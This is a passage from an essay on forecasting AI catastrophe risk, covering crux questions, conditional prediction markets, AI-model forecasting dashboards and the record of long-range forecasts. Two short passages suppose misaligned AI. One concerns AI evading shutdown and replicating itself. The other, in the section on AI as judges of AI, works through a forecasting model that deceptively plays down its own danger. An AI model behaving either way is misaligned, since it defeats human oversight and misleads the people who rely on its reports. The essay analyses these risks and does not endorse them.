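| International agreements enforce a pause in AI research of six months or more | 3% | 0.09% | 5% | 9% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |

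For each group, the most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic wouldn't change their forecast at all if the alignment researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would probably take a change of mind by people they trust as a sign that important evidence had appeared, rather than simply follow their peers.

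Some popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes. The median person in either group would learn nothing about the risk from faster economic growth or from a US law requiring developers to test AI systems before deployment. Growth of more than 15% in the world economy in some year before 2070 mattered a great deal to the worried group, but people disagreed about what it would mean. Of the 22 participants, ten would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their estimates. Some thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was on its way.

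### How much of the gap would close?

The crux that would most reduce the disagreement between the two sides was whether, by the end of 2030, METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated its effect on all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant.

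The pair in the middle of the ranking were a sceptic called Blake, who put the risk at 0.20%, and a worried participant called Yael, who put it at 22.9%. If the evaluators find these abilities, Blake's estimate would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 30.3. If they don't, Blake's would fall to 0.196% and Yael's to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points.

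Rosenberg and colleagues needed a probability for the crux to calculate the expected gap. They used 22%, a kind of average of Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5%. Weighting the two gaps by this figure gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 1.2 points, or about 5%, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

Even that one point depends on which average is used. Yael's own forecasts imply that her estimate will stay at 22.9% on average, so she should expect no narrowing. Blake thinks the evaluators are less likely to find dangerous abilities than Yael does, and so expects her estimate to fall and the gap to shrink to about 20.9 points. The expected narrowing comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely the crux is.

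Most of the expected convergence between the two sides comes from the worried participants lowering their estimates slightly if evaluators find nothing by the deadline. If the evaluators do find something, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, but only to 1%.

Resolving other questions would widen the gap between the two sides. In the middle pair for the question about the five alignment researchers, one person put the risk at 30% and the other at 0.0000001%. The worried person would lower their estimate to 15% if the researchers halved theirs, and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. The sceptic's estimate wouldn't change either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't halve their estimates, so the most likely result was a wider gap.

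No single question resolving by 2030 would therefore settle much. Several together might settle more, but the participants didn't say how they would react to combinations. Simply adding up the effects wouldn't work, because an AI that evades shutdown is also more likely to do other alarming things.

### What they still disagreed about

The sceptics and the worried group largely agreed about how capable AI will become by 2100. The sceptics' median chance that AI will surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then was 90%, compared with 88% for the worried group. They differed much more about when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group expected this by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

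The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, while the worried group gave 4%.

The two groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of outcomes. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population, or make people so miserable that they rated their lives below 4 out of 10 on average.

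| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because each is a separate median. On these numbers, much of the dispute is about timing. The worried group put nearly all the danger in this century, while the sceptics expected most of it later. But the agreement comes partly from grouping different outcomes together. The two sides remained very far apart on extinction, with the worried group giving a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause it by 2100 and the sceptics giving 0.02%.

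The two groups also had deeper disagreements that no question about 2030 could settle. The worried participants thought many advanced AI systems would develop goals that make killing people useful, or at least an acceptable side effect. The sceptics thought such goals were possible but saw no reason to think them likely. They also expected that causing extinction would remain difficult even for a powerful AI, and that governments would react to early signs of danger.

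The sceptics and the worried participants started from different assumptions about what normally happens. The sceptics thought extinction would require a long series of events to go wrong, which rarely happens, while the worried participants thought survival would require a long series of events to go right. Both sides could therefore agree that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence but disagree about which claim was extraordinary.

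Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the worried group trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did. One commenter on the institute's summary suggested that this may be because anyone predicting something unprecedented has to rely on theory, rather than because the groups differ in temperament. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. Both points seem right, since the lack of a precedent can explain why the worried group relies on theory without making its arguments more reliable.

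Comparing cruxes one at a time may also miss differences in how people connect events. The post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another person's whole chain of events and filling in one's own probabilities. Two people who do this would at least see which link they disagree about.

### Do people know how they would react?

Everything so far assumes that people can predict their own reactions, and some evidence suggests they can't do so reliably. In ten-minute forecasts, the worried group's median estimate was that two escalating AI disasters by 2030 would raise the risk to 37%. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, below their starting point of 25%. On a quick reading, the disasters had looked like a warning of worse to come, but with more time, many of them thought the disasters would make governments act.

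The worried participants also often said that particular policies would hardly change their estimates. Yet some lowered their estimates during the project because governments were paying more attention to AI.

The samples were also very small. When Rosenberg and colleagues resampled the participants to see how much the rankings depended on who had taken part, a few of the top cruxes kept their ranks, but most of the others could have changed rank by chance. Most of the questions resolve by the end of 2030, when researchers can compare how participants said they would change their minds with how they actually did.

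### Slow and rapid progress

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts considered how fast AI will advance by 2030, which is a much larger crux. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at the 10% threshold in each scenario, next to the panel's forecasts without a scenario.

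| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | No scenario | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The panel's risk estimate is about 12 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2030, and five times as high for the later dates. If every future were either slow or rapid, the panel's overall estimate of 5% for 2100 would imply a 37.5% chance of rapid progress, and learning which scenario was true would change that estimate by 3.75 percentage points on average. This probably overstates the value of the crux, since many futures lie between the two scenarios. Even so, the speed of progress seems to affect this panel's estimates more than most narrower questions about AI's abilities affected those of the 2023 participants.

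The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. With rapid progress, the median estimate was 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. Some forecasters thought AI would become so involved in everything that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it.

Slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk to a fifth, because a world with rapid progress by 2030 may also have fiercer competition between companies or weaker regulation, and these could account for part of the extra danger. The forecasters did argue that faster progress leaves less time for governments and society to adapt, so slowing AI down would probably reduce the risk somewhat, but we can't tell from their forecasts by how much.

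The same problem affects the 2023 forecasts about a pause. The worried group put the risk at 9% if international agreements enforce a pause of at least six months, and at about 22% if they don't. A six-month delay alone seems unlikely to remove more than half the danger. The lower forecast more likely reflects that countries able to agree on a pause and enforce it would also be careful in other ways. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants took this kind of evidence into account, and warn against reading the forecasts as estimates of the policies' effects.

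### Using markets to choose policies

Policymakers need to know what would happen if they acted, and some economists think markets could provide that information. In a conditional prediction market, the exchange cancels all trades and returns the money if a stated condition isn't met.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, but the exchange refunds everyone if governments don't sign an AI treaty by 2030. A trader who pays p for the contract gets p back in futures without a treaty, so only the futures with one matter. Leaving aside the long wait and the danger that nobody will survive to collect, the trader's expected profit is

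P(treaty) × [P(catastrophe given treaty) − p].

This is zero when p equals the probability of a catastrophe given the treaty. A second contract, identical except that the exchange cancels it if governments sign, gives the probability without the treaty. The difference between the two prices then looks like the treaty's effect.

Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed selling tickets to a refuge, wants governments to use such markets to make decisions. Under his system, futarchy, voters and their representatives decide how to measure national welfare, and the government adopts a policy when traders expect welfare to be higher with it than without it. Lobbyists could still argue for a bad policy, but they would lose money if they bet on their claims. People with useful knowledge could profit from it without persuading a committee.

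### Why a good policy can look harmful

The price reflects both what a treaty would do and everything that signing it would reveal about the world. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will become visibly dangerous before governments decide whether to sign a treaty, and they are much more likely to sign if it does. The treaty would cut the risk by 40% in either case.

| | AI is visibly dangerous | AI isn't visibly dangerous |
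|---|---|---|
| Chance of a treaty | 80% | 20% |
| Risk without a treaty | 10% | 1% |
| Risk with a treaty | 6% | 0.6% |

Of the futures with a treaty, 80% are visibly dangerous. The contract that assumes a treaty should therefore trade at

0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 0.6% = 4.9%.

Of the futures without a treaty, only 20% are visibly dangerous, so the other contract should trade at

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%.

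If governments always signed the treaty, the risk would be 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 0.6% = 3.3%, and if they never signed, it would be 5.5%. But a government that follows these prices will reject the treaty, because the risk looks much higher with it. This can happen even if the traders make no mistake and the market is perfectly efficient, because the prices measure the risk in cases where governments choose to sign or not, rather than the effect of signing.

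Statisticians call this confounding. It is why people in hospital are sicker than people at home even if hospitals cure many of them. It can also make a policy look better than it is, as it probably did in the forecasts about a pause.

### Can better rules remove the bias?

The bias in the example would disappear if traders knew everything the government knew when it decided. If the danger became visible while the market was still open, prices would move to 6% with a treaty and 10% without one. If no danger appeared before the market closed, they would move to 0.6% and 1%. Either way, the prices would reflect the treaty's true effect. An exchange could therefore keep trading open until the government decides, and officials could publish their evidence beforehand or trade on it themselves. These measures work less well when governments act on secret intelligence, as they might with a dangerous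 AI system.

Organisers could also open a separate market for each situation, such as a treaty after a visible danger and a treaty without one. But they would have to think of every important difference between worlds where governments sign and worlds where they don't. Each extra difference would also divide the traders among more markets, and markets on AI catastrophe already have too few traders.

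The most reliable remedy is to randomize some decisions. A government could promise a 10% chance of deciding by coin toss, and the exchange could cancel all trades unless the coin is tossed. Visible danger would then have no influence on the decisions that settle trades, and the prices would be 3.3% with a treaty and 5.5% without one. If the exchange also settled trades on the government's other decisions, the prices would be about 4.8% and 3.1%, and the treaty would still look harmful.

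However, randomising would give traders little reason to do careful research. The exchange would refund 90% of the trades, and then half of the rest because only one of the two conditions can come true. The government would also have to accept a 5% chance that the coin picks the option it would otherwise have rejected. A city could set parking fees this way, but it is hard to imagine countries doing the same with a treaty they believe protects humanity.

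Organisers could shorten the wait by having traders forecast a nearer outcome, such as the median expert's 2030 estimate of the risk with and without the treaty. The exchange could then pay within a few years, but the confounding would remain, since visible danger would raise the experts' estimates too. The choice of experts would also matter. The 2023 sceptics would ignore a change of mind by alignment researchers, so they would learn nothing from a market based on those researchers' estimates.

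Forecasters are trying a version of the idea without money. In August 2024, Metaculus published four of the most informative questions from the interviews as conditional pairs in *Conditional Trees* (2024). People forecast the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, first assuming that an earlier event happens and then assuming that it doesn't. These pairs can show which events forecasters regard as warning signs, but only one forecast in each pair can be scored, and the series doesn't close until July 2100.

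## Can AI systems make the forecasts instead?

People get tired of answering conditional questions, and their answers go out of date as AI advances. AI systems can answer thousands of questions and answer them again a week later. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes, including those that AI might cause.

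### How the dashboard works

The forecasts come from four large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute chooses the eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI ability into one number, but it takes only one model from each family (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). At launch, the four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

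In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web every week, chooses what to read, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The headline figure is the unweighted median, which for four forecasts is the average of the middle two.

The main questions use the threshold of 10% of humanity, with deadlines from six months away to 2100. Others cover disempowerment and smaller harms from epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI. The smaller harms can meet a threshold through deaths, illness or economic damage. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, which is $2.2 million per death. A high probability on such a question may therefore mostly reflect financial losses.

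The table gives the medians from 10 September 2026. For the last column, AI must be the proximate cause.

| Catastrophe | Any cause | Caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| By the end of 2030 | 1.1% | 0.47% |
| By the end of 2050 | 8.5% | 6% |
| By the end of 2100 | 19% | 12.3% |

These figures imply a yearly risk from AI of about 0.01% in the first year, 0.14% from then until the end of 2030, 0.28% until 2050 and 0.13% afterwards. The median forecasts of the human experts on the institute's standing panel, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, imply a lower and nearly constant yearly risk.

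For 2050 the models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was about 6%, which is the average of the middle two forecasts, so neither of those can be much below 4.5%. Opus 5 was therefore far below the other three models, which were fairly close together. The mean of the four forecasts would have been about 5.3%.

The models also forecast the top score on the capabilities index for 10 March 2027, with a median of 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, it gave a higher probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The ensemble's probability rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. This result needs extra caution because the institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting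 Agenda*, which reports the test, adds that experts at the institute still thought AI systems were worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts.

### What the benchmark measures

The institute takes these forecasts seriously mainly because of how AI systems have performed on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. The paper *ForecastBench* (2024) explains that the test uses only questions that are unresolved when a system submits its forecasts. On older questions, a model might remember the answer from its training data.

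Half of the questions in the comparison are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The rest are "market questions", which come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and another forecasting site, and often concern one-off events. AI systems have an obvious advantage on dataset questions, because answering them well depends on looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before.

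The human baseline dates from 2024. Each participant answered 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025). In October 2025 the superforecasters led with a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in the comparison, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* A perfectly calibrated forecaster who is always 91% sure would score about 0.081, and one who is always 89% sure would score about 0.1.

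The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Some developers claimed that their systems had caught up earlier. *AIA Forecaster* (Stadie, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reported that a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater had matched superforecasters on the benchmark. In that system, several AI agents search the news and make forecasts, another agent reconciles the forecasts, and a statistical correction adjusts for the models' typical biases.

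In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reached the same conclusion about other systems in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The p-value for the difference between the top system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters was 0.41. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these differences is statistically significant, but this doesn't prove equality, since a small sample can hide a real difference. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI had done before.

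The institute cautions that the superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, so it has to extrapolate how they would have done on later questions, and the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It also says that the rankings may change as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlap so much that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. It also says the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the criticism is reasonable. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

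A contest against live human opponents gives some independent support. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, though.

### From a few months to 2050

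None of this tests forecasts over decades. The Metaculus Cup lasts four months. On ForecastBench, a system can enter the main rankings 50 days after submission. The human forecasts there date from 2024, so no question used to score them by July 2026 can have run for much more than two years. If parity with superforecasters held for forecasts to 2050, AIRO's forecasts would be as accurate as superforecasters' long-range forecasts, whose accuracy is disputed.

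The systems that reached parity also differ from those on the dashboard. Cassi's system generates sub-questions, filters the sources it finds, and combines several models' forecasts. AIRO uses general-purpose models that do their own research. Astral Codex Ten estimates that such models are about six months behind the specialised systems. If that is right, the gap is small.

A more serious problem is that the Brier score penalizes errors about rare events only weakly. Suppose every question on a benchmark concerned an event with a 0.5% chance. A system that always forecast 5% would exaggerate the risk tenfold, but its expected score would be only 0.002 worse than that of a system that always forecast 0.5%. That difference is a tenth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025. A system could therefore match superforecasters on the benchmark and still be badly wrong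 about small probabilities.

AIRO's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 12.3%, almost six times the 2.13% that superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and very close to the AI experts' 12%. Four years of AI progress could explain some of the difference from the superforecasters. But if parity with superforecasters meant that the models reason about the distant future as superforecasters do, it is odd that their estimate is so close to the experts'.

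AI systems may also be especially bad at forecasting AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, that year. Some experts regard such misses as a single large error, because AI's abilities tend to advance together. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often something has happened and adjusts a little, fails in this field. If it does, forecasts of AI risk could also be too low.

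An ideal test would remove everything a model knows about recent decades and then have it forecast them. Forecasting companies already do something similar over shorter periods, by giving their systems snapshots of old data and checking how different instructions would have changed the forecasts. A test over decades would require training a capable model only on old text, and there is far less old text to learn from.

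### Do the models repeat what people have published?

A model researching AI risk will easily find the estimates from the 2022 tournament, the expert surveys and Metaculus online, and its training data probably included many of them. AIRO's figure for 2050 is three times as high as that of the institute's latest expert panel, so it isn't simply copying the panel. But published estimates vary so much that almost any answer would be close to one of them.

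There is some evidence that language models rely on other people's forecasts when they can. In a June preprint, Vaticinus Research (2026), a little-known group, analysed about 371,000 forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions and found that the models added almost nothing to the public market price, about 0.001 on a logarithmic scale. That is roughly as useful as learning that an event with a market price of 50% has a true chance of 52%. In the one available round of human forecasts, superforecasters added at least ten times as much. The finding needs checking by others. A system that mostly copies a good market price will get a good Brier score, but there is no good market price to copy for an AI catastrophe in 2050.

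Asking a model to ignore published estimates doesn't solve the problem. Opper, an AI software company, published an informal poll in which one model, according to its own response, used no outside figures. It multiplied 0.65, 0.45 and 0.92 to get a 27% risk from advanced AI. The model had no data for these numbers, and it can't reliably identify which training texts led to them. Another model in the poll multiplied its own invented numbers and got 12%.

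A better check would be to run the same model with and without web pages that contain risk estimates. This would at least show how much the searches affect its forecasts. The institute would also need to keep AIRO's own results out of the searches, or a model might find last week's median and use it as evidence.

### How much does the wording matter?

One model in another Opper poll gave 18% in answer to a differently worded question. The questions were imprecise and the polls may have used different models, so they can't show how much of the variation came from the wording.

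The institute's experts gave Astral Codex Ten a clearer example. If someone tells a model to forecast from the viewpoint of people who expect very rapid AI progress, it raises its estimates on every question about AI without really working out what that view implies. A person who held that view might raise some estimates and lower others.

The effect of wording on forecasts is easier to study in models than in people. A researcher could take the "1 in X" experiment that accompanied the 2022 tournament and repeat it on AIRO's four models in an afternoon. They could also try a hundred other wordings and publish the range of answers next to the median.

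### Are four models four opinions?

Averaging helps most when forecasters make different mistakes. If any two forecasts have errors with correlation ρ, the average of n equally good forecasts is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With four models and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to 1.6 independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.8 it is about 1.2. (The formula is for means, but the problem is the same for medians.)

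AIRO's models are probably highly correlated. They come from only two companies, their developers trained them on much of the same text, and they search the same web. Their forecasts range from 1.5% to 7.5%, so they aren't copies of each other, but the range wouldn't reveal a mistake they all share. Human experts also read the same papers, but they have different careers and argue with different people. The institute could use ForecastBench to measure how often models are wrong in the same direction on short-term questions.

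Choosing the models by capability creates another difficulty, because the median can change when a new model replaces an old one, even without any news about the risk. For example, if the two middle forecasts for 2050 were 5% and 7%, replacing Opus 5 with a newer model that answered 7% would raise the median from 6% to 7%.

AIRO's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 had fallen to less than 5% by the time Harford (2026) published *The problem with P(doom)*, six weeks after the launch. Its probability of a catastrophe from any cause was still 8.5%. The fall could be due to news, a change of models, or different search results. Running the same models several times on the same day would show how much of a weekly change is noise.

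### AI systems as judges of AI

A company decides how its models talk about AI risk, and may want them to sound reassuring or concerned. The launch figures aren't evidence of a simple company position, since Anthropic's two models differed by at least about a factor of three for 2050. But training could still push all four models' forecasts in the same direction.

The worst case is a forecasting model that hides a danger it poses. Suppose an observer thinks AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. An honest forecaster would give a low estimate 80% of the time if AI is safe and 20% of the time if it is dangerous, so a low estimate should raise the observer's confidence in safety from 50% to 80%. Now suppose that, if AI is dangerous, there is a 50% chance that the forecaster is deceptive and always gives a low estimate. The observer would then see a low estimate 60% of the time if AI is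 dangerous, so a low estimate should raise confidence in safety to only 57%.

A good score on ForecastBench wouldn't remove this worry, because a system could forecast oil prices honestly and still mislead people about itself. AIRO's estimates for 2050 and 2100 are higher than the human experts', which is mild evidence that the current models aren't playing down the risk. As models become more capable, the worry will grow and people will be more tempted to rely on them.

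### What automation makes possible

Even if the headline figures are unreliable, cheap forecasts are useful. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for one that takes ten minutes. The institute calls automated forecasting a supplement to asking people. The two could be combined by having people focus on the questions where the models disagree most.

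AIRO can ask about many sizes of disaster and many deadlines at once. Some of its questions resolve within six months, so the institute can start building a record of how well these models forecast AI-related harm, which ForecastBench doesn't provide.

Asking so many questions also makes it easier to catch contradictions. A catastrophe by 2050 can't be less likely than one by 2030, and a catastrophe caused by AI can't be more likely than one from any cause. The launch figures pass both tests. Conditional forecasts allow a stricter test. If a model puts the risk by 2030 at 0.47% overall and at 0.6% when AI's capability score is above the model's median forecast, its figure for a score below the median should be 0.34%, so that the two average 0.47%. A program can run thousands of such checks and prompt the model again when it fails one. Forecasts that pass these checks can still be inaccurate.

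Because AI systems can make many forecasts, they might also help with the confounding that makes a good treaty look harmful in a conditional market. Ten yes-or-no facts about the world, such as whether AI has become visibly dangerous, can combine in 1,024 ways. An AI system could forecast the risk with and without a treaty for each combination, which no human panel would do. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company tries something like this, and that no studies show how well it works.

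To find out, the institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times, so they can see what the decision caused and compare that with an AI system's forecast.

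## How accurate have these methods been?

The forecasts that matter most are about 2050 or 2100, and nobody can replay history to check them. For now, researchers can judge forecasters only by their record, or that of others using the same methods, on questions with known answers. Most of those questions covered a few years and had little to do with catastrophe.

### The tournament's first results

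By mid-2025, 38 of the questions from the 2022 tournament had resolved, covering AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the probabilities each group had given to results that AI systems later achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
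| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Counted as one, they give odds of about 3 to 1 that the experts are the better forecasters of AI progress. If the four questions were independent, the ratios could be multiplied under Bayes' rule, and the odds would be about 65 to 1.

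Some participants defended low forecasts for AI spending by arguing that the largest training runs had cost around $10 million for years. Assuming that a stable figure will stay stable usually works, but it failed for AI.

Both groups made the opposite mistake with climate technology, overestimating its progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

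The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on both climate questions. In both fields, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. This makes it harder to credit the AI experts with special insight, since they may simply have shared a tendency to expect a lot from their own field.

Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public were much less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

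Individual participants were nevertheless less accurate than two very simple rules, forecasting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always forecasts no change will do well on such questions, but it would also put the chance of every catastrophe at zero, so losing to it doesn't show that someone is a poor judge of catastrophes. The medians' success is more useful, because it supports the usual practice of reporting a group's median instead of one famous person's estimate. But a median can't correct an error that most of the group shares, as the AI results show.

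### Do accurate forecasters take a side?

The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so accuracy on these questions gives no reason to trust participants who were worried about extinction over those who weren't, or the reverse.

This probably rules out a strong relationship. With 169 participants, chance alone would usually produce a correlation between −0.15 and 0.15. A moderate relationship could still exist, because a score based on so few questions is a noisy measure of skill. Suppose only 30% of the variation in scores reflects skill rather than luck. A true correlation of 0.25 between skill and belief would show up as 0.25 × √0.3, or about 0.14, which researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The participants were also similar in accuracy,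 which makes any effect of skill harder to see.

The result shows only that good short-range forecasters disagree about extinction much as other participants do, so their records don't settle the dispute. Skill at short-range forecasting may still help with long-range forecasting, but researchers can't test that until they know what happens by 2100.

There are also separate reasons to doubt that the skill carries over completely. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the best forecasters in the project, which identified the superforecasters, were more intelligent, more open-minded and better informed about politics, benefited from training and teamwork, and spent more time updating their forecasts. Updating helps a great deal with elections, where polls and news arrive every week, but less with extinction, where years may pass without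 any news that both sides consider relevant.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

### Forecasts checked after 25 years

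The best evidence on longer forecasts comes from world politics. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked small groups to forecast events up to 25 years away, and the last outcomes were known in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compares the forecasts with what happened.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In each year they estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, mostly countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also considered 40 possible border changes and secessions. Some participants specialized in one of these subjects, and the others were well-educated generalists. They spent about a minute on each country.

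The table compares their Brier scores with those of a rule that gives every candidate the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the event happened. The rule is hard to beat because it uses a share that nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Share that happened | Score of the rule | Generalists | Specialists | Specialists' improvement on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
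| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | none |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 67% |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 50% |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 33% |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 36% |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 12% |

(The last column uses rounded scores, so it is approximate.)

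The nuclear specialists did well. On average, they put the chance of declaring nuclear weapons within 25 years at 72% for the countries that did so and 9% for the rest, compared with the generalists' 52% and 13%. On borders, the specialists were no more accurate than the generalists, and after 25 years neither group was much more accurate than the rule.

How fast forecasting skill decays depends on the subject. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that the error in the border forecasts grew 2.5 times as fast as the error in the nuclear forecasts. They also extend the curves beyond 25 years and project that soon after the 50-year mark, border forecasts would be no better than giving every event a 50% chance, while the nuclear specialists would still do better than that after a century. However, that is a very low standard for rare events, and the curves are based on only three time horizons.

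Questions about AI catastrophe seem more like the questions about borders than the ones about nuclear weapons. Building a nuclear bomb depends on well-understood physics and on programmes that outsiders can watch. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a future AI system might cause mass deaths, or of how governments would respond.

The nuclear result is also weaker than it looks. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers in the period, and India and Pakistan tested their weapons within weeks of each other. The main statistical test treats 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate cases, although many involve the same country. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small and that they chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

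### Do specialists exaggerate the dangers they study?

The same study tested whether specialists might exaggerate risks because they have a professional interest in the importance of their subject, a suspicion people often raise about AI experts. Nuclear specialists overestimated the spread of weapons over 25 years by about 4 percentage points, compared with 6 for generalists. When specialists put a country's chance of proliferation above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Both groups tended to underestimate the chance of border changes.

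This is one reason not to dismiss the AI experts' higher estimates as professional bias. It doesn't show that those estimates are right, because the nuclear specialists could learn from several countries that had already built bombs.

The forecasts of nuclear war are a closer parallel. In 1997, specialists gave an average estimate of 11% for the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat in the next 25 years, and generalists gave 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against the generalists' 0.73.

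Those 25 years without nuclear war were also weak evidence. If the two averages are treated as forecasts, the 25 years favour the specialists by 0.89/0.82, or about 1.09 to 1. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, nobody can know whether the true risk was tiny or the world was lucky. Even with a 5% risk every year, the world would have had a 28% chance of avoiding nuclear war for the whole period.

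### Adding up risk over time

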